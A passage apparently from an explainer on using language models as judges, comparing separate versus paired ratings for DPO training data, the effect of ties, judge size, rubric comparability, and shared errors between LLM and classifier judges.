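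*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for ratings used to create DPO training data. Llama 3.1 70B rated responses from 0 to 9, either one at a time or two together. Training on the separate ratings gave an average benchmark score of 43.5, compared with 41.5 for responses rated together. Detailed guidelines for each task lowered the score to 40.3.

The two studies may not conflict, because ties affect each differently. In best-of-N, a tie forces a random choice, but someone building a training set can drop tied pairs and keep those with a clear difference. He and colleagues got the best results from pairs whose ratings differed by 2 or 3 points. They also did better with pairs in which both responses scored at least 8, which a ranking alone could not identify.

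More capable judges don't necessarily give more comparable scores. In the filtering test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, two models from 2026, each rate every response ten times, and averaged each model's ratings. The responses kept with each judge's scores had average human ratings of 3.23 and 3.26, about the same as for the much smaller reward models.

A rubric, which lists criteria for a good response, can make the standard more explicit. But total scores are comparable across instructions only if the criteria are equally demanding, because meeting eight out of ten criteria is easier when the criteria are easy.

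Judges can also apply the same rubric consistently and still be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised classifiers on nine sets of human judgements, giving every judge the same criteria. On criteria with graded levels, the two kinds of judge agreed more with each other than with people. Passing a classifier's uncertain verdicts to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with ideal thresholds, because the judges mostly made the same mistakes. Checking rubric scores with a second AI judge will therefore miss many errors that a comparison with human judgements would reveal.
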